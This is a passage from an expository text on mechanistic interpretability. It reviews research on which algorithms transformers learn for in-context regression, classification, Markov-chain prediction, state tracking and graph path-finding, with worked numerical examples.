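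When the data had no noise, the algorithm a network matched most closely depended on its depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Although the gradient step was the closest match for one-layer networks, Akyürek and colleagues say it did not describe them well in absolute terms.

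Large networks make predictions close to those of least squares and ridge regression, but this is weak evidence about their algorithm. These methods give the best possible predictions for the data, so any network that trains well must approach those predictions, however it computes its answers. Akyürek and colleagues therefore place these comparisons at Marr's computational level. The best prediction also depends on which rules appear in training. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026), Shi, Lai and colleagues report that a network trained on a narrow family of quadratic rules had an error of 0.078 after four examples, compared with 0.677 for ridge regression that used no information about that family.

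Two methods can also agree on one prompt and differ on another. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), ridge regression with λ = 5 gives a slope of 1, as does one gradient descent step from a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.1. If the prompt contains only (1, 2), ridge regression gives 0.33 and the gradient step gives 0.2. Comparing final predictions over many prompts can separate these two methods, but it can't separate methods that both reach the least-squares solution. To separate those, researchers have to look at how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

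### Telling methods apart by their speed

The least-squares slope for the example is Σ *xᵢyᵢ* = 10 divided by *S* = Σ *xᵢ*² = 5. Newton's iteration finds 1/*S* without dividing. It starts with a guess *m* and repeats

*m* ← 2*m* − *Sm*²

Multiplying *m* by 10 gives the slope estimate. If the first guess for *m* is 0.1, the next is 0.2 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.15, so the slope estimate rises from 1 to 1.5. When each input has several numbers, *S* and *m* are matrices, but the formula has the same form.

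| Estimate of the slope | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.938 |
| Newton's iteration, starting from *m* = 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the distance to the true slope, 2, at every step. Newton's iteration squares the error as a fraction of the true slope each time, taking it from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039. The fourth Newton estimate therefore equals the eighth from gradient descent, and the fifth equals the sixteenth.

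The difference is larger when inputs vary unevenly. Suppose *S* is 1 in one direction and 100 in another. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size is above 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, the error in the first direction shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so it takes 459 steps to fall by 99 per cent. Newton's iteration needs nine steps if it starts from *m* = 0.01 in both directions. Newton's iteration is called a second-order method because it uses the curvature of the error, whereas gradient descent uses only the slope.

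In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference to study a 12-layer transformer of the kind that Garg and colleagues had trained. They froze the network and trained a separate read-out for each layer to predict the answer from that layer's values. They then looked for the number of gradient steps or Newton iterations that gave errors most similar to each layer's.

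Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. In another experiment, the inputs had 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations, as it had when the variance was equal in all directions. The high-variance directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so a network could not have solved the problem with one set of step sizes fixed during training, as in Ahn and colleagues' one-layer solution.

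This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's iteration in particular, because another second-order method, BFGS, also matched the layers at a steady rate. Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximately implement "some second-order method". The read-outs are also a kind of probe, so the network itself may not form these predictions.

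Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform *k* Newton iterations with *k* + 8 layers, using three layers to prepare the first guess and five to produce the answer. A 12-layer network built this way would complete only four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network matched, so the trained network isn't following this construction. The number of layers per iteration depends mostly on the network's design. An earlier construction used 13 layers for each iteration, while the one in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used two layers of linear attention.

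The two accounts are also closer than they sound. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that GD++ transforms inputs in a way that resembles a rough approximation of the inverse that Newton's method computes. Fu and colleagues cite a later result by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's iteration and converge as fast as a second-order method. Whether we call such a network's method improved gradient descent or approximate Newton depends partly on how detailed our comparison is.

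The speed test does distinguish transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads a prompt one item at a time and has limited memory. Fu and colleagues found that an LSTM's predictions did not improve from layer to layer and fitted recent examples better than early ones. The LSTM behaved more like online gradient descent, which updates its estimate after each example without revisiting earlier ones.

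### Looking for the intermediate quantities

Akyürek and colleagues used probes to try to read two quantities from each layer of networks trained on inputs of four numbers. These were the sum of each input times its answer (10 in the example) and the least-squares weights (2 in the example). The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the same order in which a textbook calculation would produce them. The sum was harder to read from a control network trained with the same rule in every prompt, which therefore didn't need to learn from examples.

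These quantities don't identify the method, because least squares, ridge regression and Newton's iteration all use the sum, and gradient descent uses it in its first step. All of these methods except ridge regression compute or approach the least-squares weights. Probes with a hidden layer worked better than linear probes, so the network stores both quantities less directly than Akyürek and colleagues' constructions do.

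An interchange intervention could separate gradient descent from Newton's iteration, because the known constructions use the answers at different times. In Fu and colleagues' construction, the network computes the inverse from the inputs alone and uses the answers only at the end. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, every layer uses the part of the answers not yet fitted. Suppose we run a network on (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the slope is 2, and after two steps replace its internal values for these examples with those from the same point in a run on (1, 4) and (2, 8), where the slope is 4. A network using Newton's iteration should then predict with a slope of 4. One using gradient descent with a step of 0.1 should approach a slope of 2.5, the sum of the 1.5 it had reached in the first run and the 1 left to fit in the second.

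A test on altered prompts gives a reason to doubt that trained transformers follow any of the textbook methods exactly. If a network computes least squares, a prompt that misleads it should mislead least squares in the same way. For example, changing (2, 4) to (2, 9) raises the least-squares slope from 2 to 4, so the network's answer for an input of 3 should rise from 6 to 12. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues studied adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to a prompt meant to make the prediction wrong. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) summarises their results, reporting that attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical methods, and also between transformers trained from different random starting weights.

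If matching an algorithm's outputs should include matching its errors, these networks fail even the weakest test of rediscovery. But the attacked prompts may be unlike anything in training, so the networks could still approximate a textbook method on ordinary prompts. If they do, the poor transfer of attacks between transformers suggests that each network departs from that method in its own way.

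### Softmax attention and classification

Much of the theory concerns linear attention, but language models use softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step on the regression task, while two heads came much closer. Softmax uses the exponential function, and for small *z*, *e*^*z* is about 1 + *z*. If one head computes roughly 1 + *z* and the other 1 − *z*, subtracting the second from the first leaves 2*z*, the linear weight required for a gradient step. They saw this cancellation in the trained weights, although it was still difficult to get the two heads' error as low as that of gradient descent.

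Softmax also makes copying easier. In Garg and colleagues' prompts, an input and its answer occupy separate positions, but the gradient construction requires both in the same position. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer networks on prompts in this format, the networks matched one gradient step instead of two. The first layer appeared to copy each answer to its input's position, which left only the second layer for the gradient step. Training succeeded only when the first layer had a softmax.

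Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, moved from regression to classification. Their prompts contained 100 points on a sphere, each labelled with one of five classes, and a new point to classify. Single layers with linear attention again learned to take one gradient step. With softmax attention, the score of a class was close to

*c* × (Σ over the class of exp(*xᵢ* · *x*/σ²)) / (Σ over all examples of exp(*xᵢ* · *x*/σ²))

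Training sets the constants *c* and σ. A small σ gives nearby examples much more influence than distant ones. If one example of class A is 10° from the new point and three examples of class B are 60° away, linear attention gives class A a weight of 0.98 and class B a total of 1.5, so class B wins. With σ² = 0.1, softmax attention gives the nearby example more than 100 times the weight of each distant one, so class A wins.

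Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this formula as one step of kernel gradient descent (gradient descent on transformed inputs) with a step size that depends on the prompt. On 512 prompts, the trained layer and this method had almost the same loss and assigned almost the same probability to the correct class. One can also describe the formula as kernel smoothing, a vote in which similar examples count for more. Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that the two descriptions are equivalent for a single attention layer, so no experiment on one layer can distinguish them. The descriptions differ once several layers revise the prediction in turn.

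Most of the softmax networks learned to attend to the examples most similar to the new point and copy their labels. Others learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels.

Zhang and Cao studied networks with several softmax layers on a classification task with two classes. They write each example as *z* = *yx*, where *y* is 1 or −1, and the task is to find a vector θ that makes every θ · *z* positive. One common loss for this task is the sum of exp(−θ · *zᵢ*). Its gradient is minus the sum of the examples, each weighted by exp(−θ · *zᵢ*). The softmax divides these weights by their total, which is the loss. Each softmax layer can therefore perform one step of *normalized* gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the loss. As the steps continue, the examples with the smallest θ · *zᵢ* get most of the weight, and θ turns towards the direction that separates the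 two classes by the widest margin.

Giannou and colleagues proved that transformers with linear attention and ReLU layers can also approximate a second-order method for a similar task, but this result again concerns what a network can express. Zhang and Cao also studied training, and proved that a single softmax layer trained to imitate one step of plain gradient descent learns normalized gradient descent instead. They then apply the trained layer repeatedly to take more steps.

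## What decides the in-context algorithm, and do language models use it?

In most of the regression experiments above, each training prompt had a new random rule. Raventós and colleagues instead trained transformers on prompts that reused a limited set of rules. A network can then reduce its training error the most by learning the set itself rather than a general method such as ridge regression. The networks learned the set only when it was small.

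### From a list of rules to ridge regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), each prompt had up to 16 examples with inputs of eight numbers. The answers included random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The researchers drew *M* rules at random before training and used one of them in each prompt. The best possible predictor for such prompts is a weighted average of the *M* rules, in which rule *wᵢ* has a weight proportional to

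exp(−Σ (*yⱼ* − *wᵢ* · *xⱼ*)² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over the examples, so a rule that fits them badly counts for almost nothing. This is a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a prior (a set of possible rules and their probabilities) and updates it using the examples. Its prior contains only the *M* training rules. If the prior is instead a normal distribution over all rules, the best predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ²:

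*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

Here the rows of *X* are the inputs, *y* lists the answers, and *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose a network was trained only on the slopes 1 and 2.5, and the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2. The total squared errors of the two training slopes are 5 and 1.25, so the first predictor weights 2.5 about 1,800 times as heavily as 1 and predicts a slope of almost exactly 2.5. Ridge regression gives 10/5.25 = 1.90. More examples from the same line bring ridge regression closer to 2, but the first predictor stays at 2.5.

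With up to about 64 training rules, the networks behaved like the first predictor, doing as well as possible on those rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, their predictions approached those of ridge regression. They then did much better than the first predictor on new rules but worse on the training rules, even though training optimized their performance on the training rules.

To find out whether this was a real change of method, Raventós and colleagues trained the networks on more prompts without adding rules. The extra training moved networks trained on up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) rules away from ridge regression, and moved those trained on 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more closer to it. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules, and training it four times as long didn't change this.

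The researchers tested whether the network only seemed to use ridge regression because it remembered thousands of rules imprecisely. They blurred each rule in the first predictor by the amount that worked best on new rules, but the network still did better. The threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the length of the inputs, and weight decay lowered it. In the smaller network, extra layers or longer embeddings raised it.

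Training on a narrow family of rules can also help a network. The low error Shi and colleagues found on one such family of quadratic rules depended on training on that family alone. A network trained in the same way on all quadratic rules had an error of 0.667 after four examples, hardly better than ridge regression.

As with networks trained on unlimited rules, a match with ridge regression doesn't show how the network computes its predictions.

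### Strategies that replace one another

The strategy can also change during training. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain chooses each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend only on the symbol before it. They generated between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten possible symbols, and drew each training sequence from one of them.

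They compared the networks with four strategies. Two of them, which they call inference, use only the sequence in the prompt. *Unigram inference* predicts each symbol as often as it has appeared so far. *Bigram inference* counts pairs, and gives symbol *j* after symbol *i* the probability

(1 + times *j* followed *i*) / (*k* + times any symbol followed *i*)

where *k* is the number of different symbols. Take the sequence A B A C A B A, with three symbols. Unigram inference predicts another A with probability 4/7, although A has never followed A. Bigram inference gives B a probability of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6.

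The other two strategies, *unigram retrieval* and *bigram retrieval*, use the counts to work out which training chain probably produced the sequence and then predict with that chain's probabilities. They work better on the training chains but worse on new ones.

Two tests distinguish the strategies. The first shuffles the sequence, which changes the predictions only if the network uses pairs. The second gives the network a sequence from a new chain. If the network uses retrieval, its predictions are closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random chains.

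With enough training, the networks used retrieval if there were few training chains and bigram inference if there were many. With an intermediate number, a network could change strategy more than once. With 64 chains, one network went from unigram inference to bigram inference and then, after about 1,000 training steps, slowly to bigram retrieval. The last change improved its predictions for the training chains but worsened them for new ones. Researchers call this loss of in-context learning *transience*.

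A weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. Weights fitted only on the training chains also predicted when performance on new chains would rise and fall. Park and colleagues also found evidence inside the networks, which they describe as preliminary. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from the hidden units while a network was using bigram retrieval, but not while it was using bigram inference.

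The network's design affected the result, as it did with attention in modular addition. When the embedding was four times as long, bigram inference appeared only with 16 times as many chains, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more of them. With two symbols instead of ten, the chains were so easy to memorise that bigram inference hardly ever appeared.

### How attention counts pairs

To use pairs, a network has to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, can do this together with a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies each symbol to the next position. The induction head then finds positions where the copied symbol matches the current one, and raises the scores of the symbols at those positions.

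In A B A C A B A, the current symbol is A, so the induction head attends to B, C and B. If it attends to them equally, B gets two thirds of the weight and C one third. These are the pair frequencies that bigram inference uses, apart from the constants 1 and *k* in its formula.

Park and colleagues found that induction heads always appeared after enough training if there were more than 64 chains. In another experiment, they gave the network input symbols that each stood for a pair, so it could count pairs without an induction head. Unigram retrieval then disappeared, which suggests that networks had used it earlier because the heads needed for pairs took longer to form.

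Induction heads tend to appear suddenly during training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that in-context learning improves sharply at the same time. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), induction heads take longer to form when training sequences are longer.

### Predicting which strategy wins

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for when such changes happen. The researchers studied regression, classification, and a task in which the network estimates the proportions of different balls in an urn. For each task, they compared a *memorizing* predictor, whose prior contains only the training tasks, with a *generalizing* predictor, whose prior covers all possible tasks.

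In their model, a network's prediction is an average of the two. The memorizing predictor has the weight 1/(1 + *e*^(−η)), where

η = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − Δ*K*

*N* is the number of training steps. Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is its extra complexity. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and raising the compressed size to a power β. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so Δ*K* grows with the number of tasks.

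Early in training, *N* is small and the simpler, generalizing predictor has most of the weight. As *N* grows, the better fit of the memorizing predictor counts for more. The two have equal weight when

*N* = (Δ*K* / γΔ*L*)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, this point would come four times as late if Δ*K* doubled. More tasks therefore delay memorisation, possibly until after training ends, which would look like a threshold in the number of tasks.

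Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using networks saved at various points in 11 training runs. Their model then explained an average of 97 per cent of the variation in predictions on the regression task, and did about as well on the other two. Its penalty for complexity was smaller for wider networks, which memorised more.

Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In the urn task, however, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorisation even with many training tasks, as their formula predicts. The two results may be compatible, since the formula also implies that this drift can take extremely long when the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

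Wurgaft and colleagues argue that their model's accuracy is evidence that it is faithful to how the network works. But the model predicts the network's outputs without using its weights, so it can't show that the network computes two separate predictions and averages them. Strategies may also cooperate as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks that ended up combining memorised information with the context, and reports that one strategy could help another to form.

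### Do language models perform gradient descent?

Language models learn from ordinary text, which contains few neat lists of examples, so results from small networks may not apply to them. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that GPT models nevertheless perform gradient descent implicitly when they read examples in a prompt. On this view, the prompt acts like fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples.

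Their argument starts with a layer whose weights are *W*. Gradient descent adds to *W* a sum of products of error signals *eᵢ* and earlier inputs *xᵢ*. For a new input *x*, the layer's output becomes

*Wx* + Σ *eᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

Without the softmax, attention to the examples in a prompt adds a term of the same form, Σ *vᵢ* (*kᵢ* · *q*), where the model computes *vᵢ* and *kᵢ* from example *i* and *q* from the new input. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the *vᵢ* as gradients. But every linear attention layer has this form, whatever its weights, so the algebra doesn't show that the *vᵢ* are error signals or that adding them reduces any error.

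They also compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models on six text classification datasets. They fine-tuned some of the attention weights, taking one step for each example used in the prompts. Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86 per cent in the smaller model and 89 per cent in the larger. This overlap is less impressive on datasets where prompting gets nearly everything right, such as one set of film reviews on which the smaller model was right 92.7 per cent of the time with prompting and 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning.

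Their other evidence was that prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention outputs in similar directions. The average cosine between the two changes was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that this measure can make unrelated changes look similar, because it rescales the outputs to a fixed length before subtracting them. They calculated that two random changes of a certain size would score 0.25.

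They removed the rescaling and retested the smaller model, along with an untrained version, which could not have learned to learn from examples. They also compared changes in the attention weights.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
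| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The trained model's outputs changed in a more similar direction on only one dataset, but its attention weights did so on three. Some similarity may therefore come from training, though most of the scores are low.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that in fine-tuning, the change to each layer depends on the layers after it. When a model reads a prompt, information can't flow from later layers to earlier ones. They designed a form of gradient descent that updates each layer using only that layer's own prediction. With this method, the average similarity was still low, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the attention weights.

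Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights performs gradient descent, which the handwritten constructions prove, from the claim that training on text produces such weights. They tested the second claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the attention matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, but the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This rules out the handwritten weights but not the algorithm, because different weights can produce the same results, as the work on single layers showed.

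Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on the average error over all examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in its prompt. Reordering also changed these predictions more than it changed predictions after fine-tuning with two other forms of gradient descent. This rules out exact equivalence with gradient descent, although the model could still do something similar that also depends on the examples' positions.

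Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next words or word fragments after prompting and after fine-tuning. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But the lists from versions of the model fine-tuned with different training settings also overlapped little, so this measure can't rule out that prompting is gradient descent.

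Prompting was also usually more accurate than fine-tuning on the same few examples. On a news dataset, fine-tuning reached 42 per cent accuracy with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, which encourages overfitting, whereas Dai and colleagues used only one.

These results count against the claim that a prompt works like fine-tuning the model itself. They are weaker evidence about the claim tested in small networks, that a transformer fits a simpler model inside its layers. Shen and colleagues tried to test this second claim by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, but nobody knows where in a language model such an inner model would be.

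Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the idea to prompts that contain earlier answers with scores. They prove that attention with particular weights can imitate policy gradient, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In experiments, language models shifted towards the high-scoring answers.

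### Copying in language models

The evidence for induction heads in language models is more direct, because researchers can remove them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in copying sequences literally. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before, but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

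In-context learning doesn't depend on induction heads alone, however. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small models it examined, but removing the ordinary hidden units in the same layer harmed copying at least as much as removing the strongest induction head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. Removing induction heads did more harm to predictions late in a text, while removing function-vector heads did more harm to learning from a few examples.

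Researchers also dispute whether copying explains how models learn structure from a prompt. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, on random walks between words arranged in a grid or a ring. The model learned to predict neighbouring words. Arditi had argued earlier in 2026 that induction heads fully explain this, because they can copy steps from earlier in the walk.

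Kowalyshyn and colleagues think the model also represents the overall arrangement. When a prompt mixed both kinds of walk, the model's internal values for the words formed a grid in some directions and a ring in others. The researchers also copied late-layer values from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt was 1,400 words long and probably included those pairs, so the copied values could already have contained induction heads' predictions. A stronger test would leave certain pairs out of both prompts.

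### Fitting curves with language models

Language models can also do regression on numbers written as text. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models up to 49 points from random curves. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression, which predicts new points from an assumption about how smooth the curve is. Their errors were also well below what would be expected from copying the nearest example's answer, so simple copying can't explain the results.

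Akata and colleagues then tried to identify the models' prior by finding which assumption about smoothness made the models' predictions most likely. The best match was a prior for very rough curves. But the rough prior was also the best match when they applied the same test to Gaussian processes that assumed smooth curves. After a correction for this bias, smoother priors sometimes fitted the language models better, so it remains unclear which prior the models use. Further training on smooth curves did move the models' predictions towards a smooth prior.

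## Do networks learn textbook algorithms for tasks with many steps?

Many textbook algorithms run a loop until the task is finished, with each step using the result of the one before. A transformer can't loop for as long as a task requires. Its attention moves information between positions once per layer, so a six-layer network can perform at most six dependent steps of this kind before it outputs a symbol. On longer tasks, it has to do several steps at once, use a different algorithm, or guess.

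### Finding a path from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. A tree consists of nodes joined by arrows, and every node except the root has exactly one arrow leading to it. The prompt lists the arrows in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network outputs the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 nodes each, the network found the whole path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

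The textbook method is *backward chaining*, which starts at the goal and follows the arrows in reverse. This is easier than starting at the root, because a node can have two arrows leading out but only one leading in. If a tree contains 1→4, 4→7 and 7→9 and the goal is 9, we go back to 7, then 4, then the root, 1, so the first step from the root is 4.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network does the same, one arrow per layer. The first layer copies the start of each arrow to the position that holds its end, and copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In each later layer, an attention head finds the arrow that ends at the latest node and copies its start to the last position. In the example, layer 2 copies 7, layer 3 copies 4, and layer 4 copies 1. The network has five layers after the first, so it can climb five arrows.

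The researchers tested this with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 supplies the node two arrows above the goal, swapping its output between trees that have the same node there should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five arrows, the network kept nearly all of its performance after these swaps. This is good evidence that the network matches the algorithm in its steps as well as its outputs.

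To handle longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the results at positions whose symbols are no longer needed, such as commas. If one position holds B→C→G and another holds A→E→B, the last layers can join them into a path from A to G. Replacing these stored pieces with pieces from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four arrows and a large effect on paths of more than five. The last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, which is a reasonable guess when the goal is far away. The explanation is less complete for longer paths, because the stored pieces account for only part of the predictions. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the arrows from the bottom of the tree upwards.

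### Tracking a state

Backward chaining in this network still uses one layer per step. Other transformers handle sequences far longer than their number of layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite automata, which have a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. The textbook simulation applies the rule once for every input.

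Suppose the state is the order of three objects, starting with ABC, and the inputs are four instructions: swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two, swap the last two. Following them one by one gives BAC, BCA, CBA and then CAB. This takes four steps, each of which needs the previous order.

We can also combine the instructions before applying them to any objects. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two moves the first object to the end. The third and fourth instructions together do the same, and we can work out both pairs at the same time. Moving the first object to the end twice turns ABC into CAB. This takes two rounds instead of four steps, without producing the orders BAC and CBA along the way. For 100 instructions, seven rounds are enough, because each round doubles the number of instructions combined and 2⁷ is 128. Programmers call this method an *associative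 scan* and use it to spread work over many processors.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a *shortcut* if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that transformers can simulate every finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length. For some automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. For example, a transformer can tell whether a switch that starts off is on after many flips by using attention to count the flips and the next layer to check whether the count is odd. But a transformer of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers can't track the order of five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of permutations unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

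Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with up to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 networks was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences. The networks had too few layers to take one step per layer, so they can't have used the plain loop. But several shortcuts could explain the result, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks use the ones in their proofs.

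In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tried to identify the shortcut. They trained language models, mainly Pythia with 160 million weights, to give the state after each step in a sequence of 100 permutations of three or five objects. They listed four candidate algorithms and worked out what a probe should be able to read from each layer if the model used that algorithm.

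| Algorithm | What a probe should find |
|---|---|
| Sequential | One more correct state with each layer |
| Parallel | All states after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Twice as many correct states with each layer |
| Parity-associative | The same doubling, but the parity of every state early on |

Parity is whether a permutation is even or odd. In the example above, four swaps make the result even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB as possible states. A parity-associative network computes parity first, then uses a scan to identify the correct state among those remaining.

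Li and colleagues also changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original internal values at the first few positions, one layer at a time. In a scan, the effect of the first permutation travels about twice as far with each layer, so recovering the original answer should require restoring more positions at each later layer. On both tests, some networks matched the associative algorithm and others matched the parity-associative one. None matched the sequential or parallel algorithm, although the parallel one is possible for three objects.

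A network using either algorithm would show the corresponding patterns, but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the patterns don't prove that it uses that algorithm. The second half of the parity-associative algorithm is especially unclear, because networks vary in how they store the remaining information and may partly memorise how to combine it.

Both kinds of network worked up to a certain sequence length, usually close to the training length, and then failed abruptly. Associative networks generally worked on longer sequences. In parity-associative networks, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the full state was already wrong, as we would expect if the network computes the two separately. Sometimes only the order of the training data determined which algorithm a network learned. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text,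 and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Training a network on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

Large language models can lack a reliable shortcut even when one exists. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models, including closed frontier models, on long sequences, and none robustly solved even the class of problems for which fixed-depth shortcuts exist.

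### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

A network's depth can set quite an exact limit on how many steps it can follow. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to follow chains of facts. The transformer was perfect on three-step chains, but its accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent on four steps and 25.1 per cent on five. The paper's theory had predicted that it would solve four-step chains only when the facts came in certain orders.

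In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding whether any path connects two nodes in a network of links. One textbook algorithm writes the links as a matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked or are the same node, and multiplies the matrix by itself repeatedly. After *k* − 1 multiplications, the entry for two nodes is above zero exactly when they are at most *k* links apart.

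A transformer can follow links in a graph faster than one link per layer. Suppose each node's internal values cover all nodes within distance *r*. Attention can match two nodes whose ranges overlap, which may be up to 2*r* apart. It then copies the second node's range to the first, which adds another *r*. Each layer therefore triples the distance, and *L* layers reach 3^*L* links. Ye and colleagues proved that this is the maximum for a simplified transformer with no negative weights. Trained networks with two and three layers were more than 99 per cent accurate for nodes up to 9 and 27 links apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that.

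Yet a standard two-layer transformer, trained on random graphs with 20 nodes, did not learn the algorithm. It was almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Connected nodes in these chains are at most nine links apart, so a two-layer network should be able to handle them. Ye and colleagues traced the failure to training graphs with longer paths. With only two layers, the algorithm can't connect the ends of those paths, but the network can reduce its error by guessing that nodes with many links are connected. When the researchers removed these graphs from the training data, the same kind of network also succeeded on the chains.

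A transformer can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, because each written symbol becomes input for another pass through all the layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even one-layer transformers can learn to find paths in trees this way, in either direction. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out each state, with attention that favours recent symbols, the networks learned the ordinary step-by-step solution.

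### When the design contains the algorithm

Graph neural networks are closer to textbook graph algorithms from the start. They keep a list of numbers for each node, and in each layer every node updates its list using those of its neighbours. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a source, has the same form. It sets the source's distance to 0 and all others to a very large number, and then repeats

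*d*(*v*) ← min over neighbours *u* of (*d*(*u*) + length of the link from *u* to *v*)

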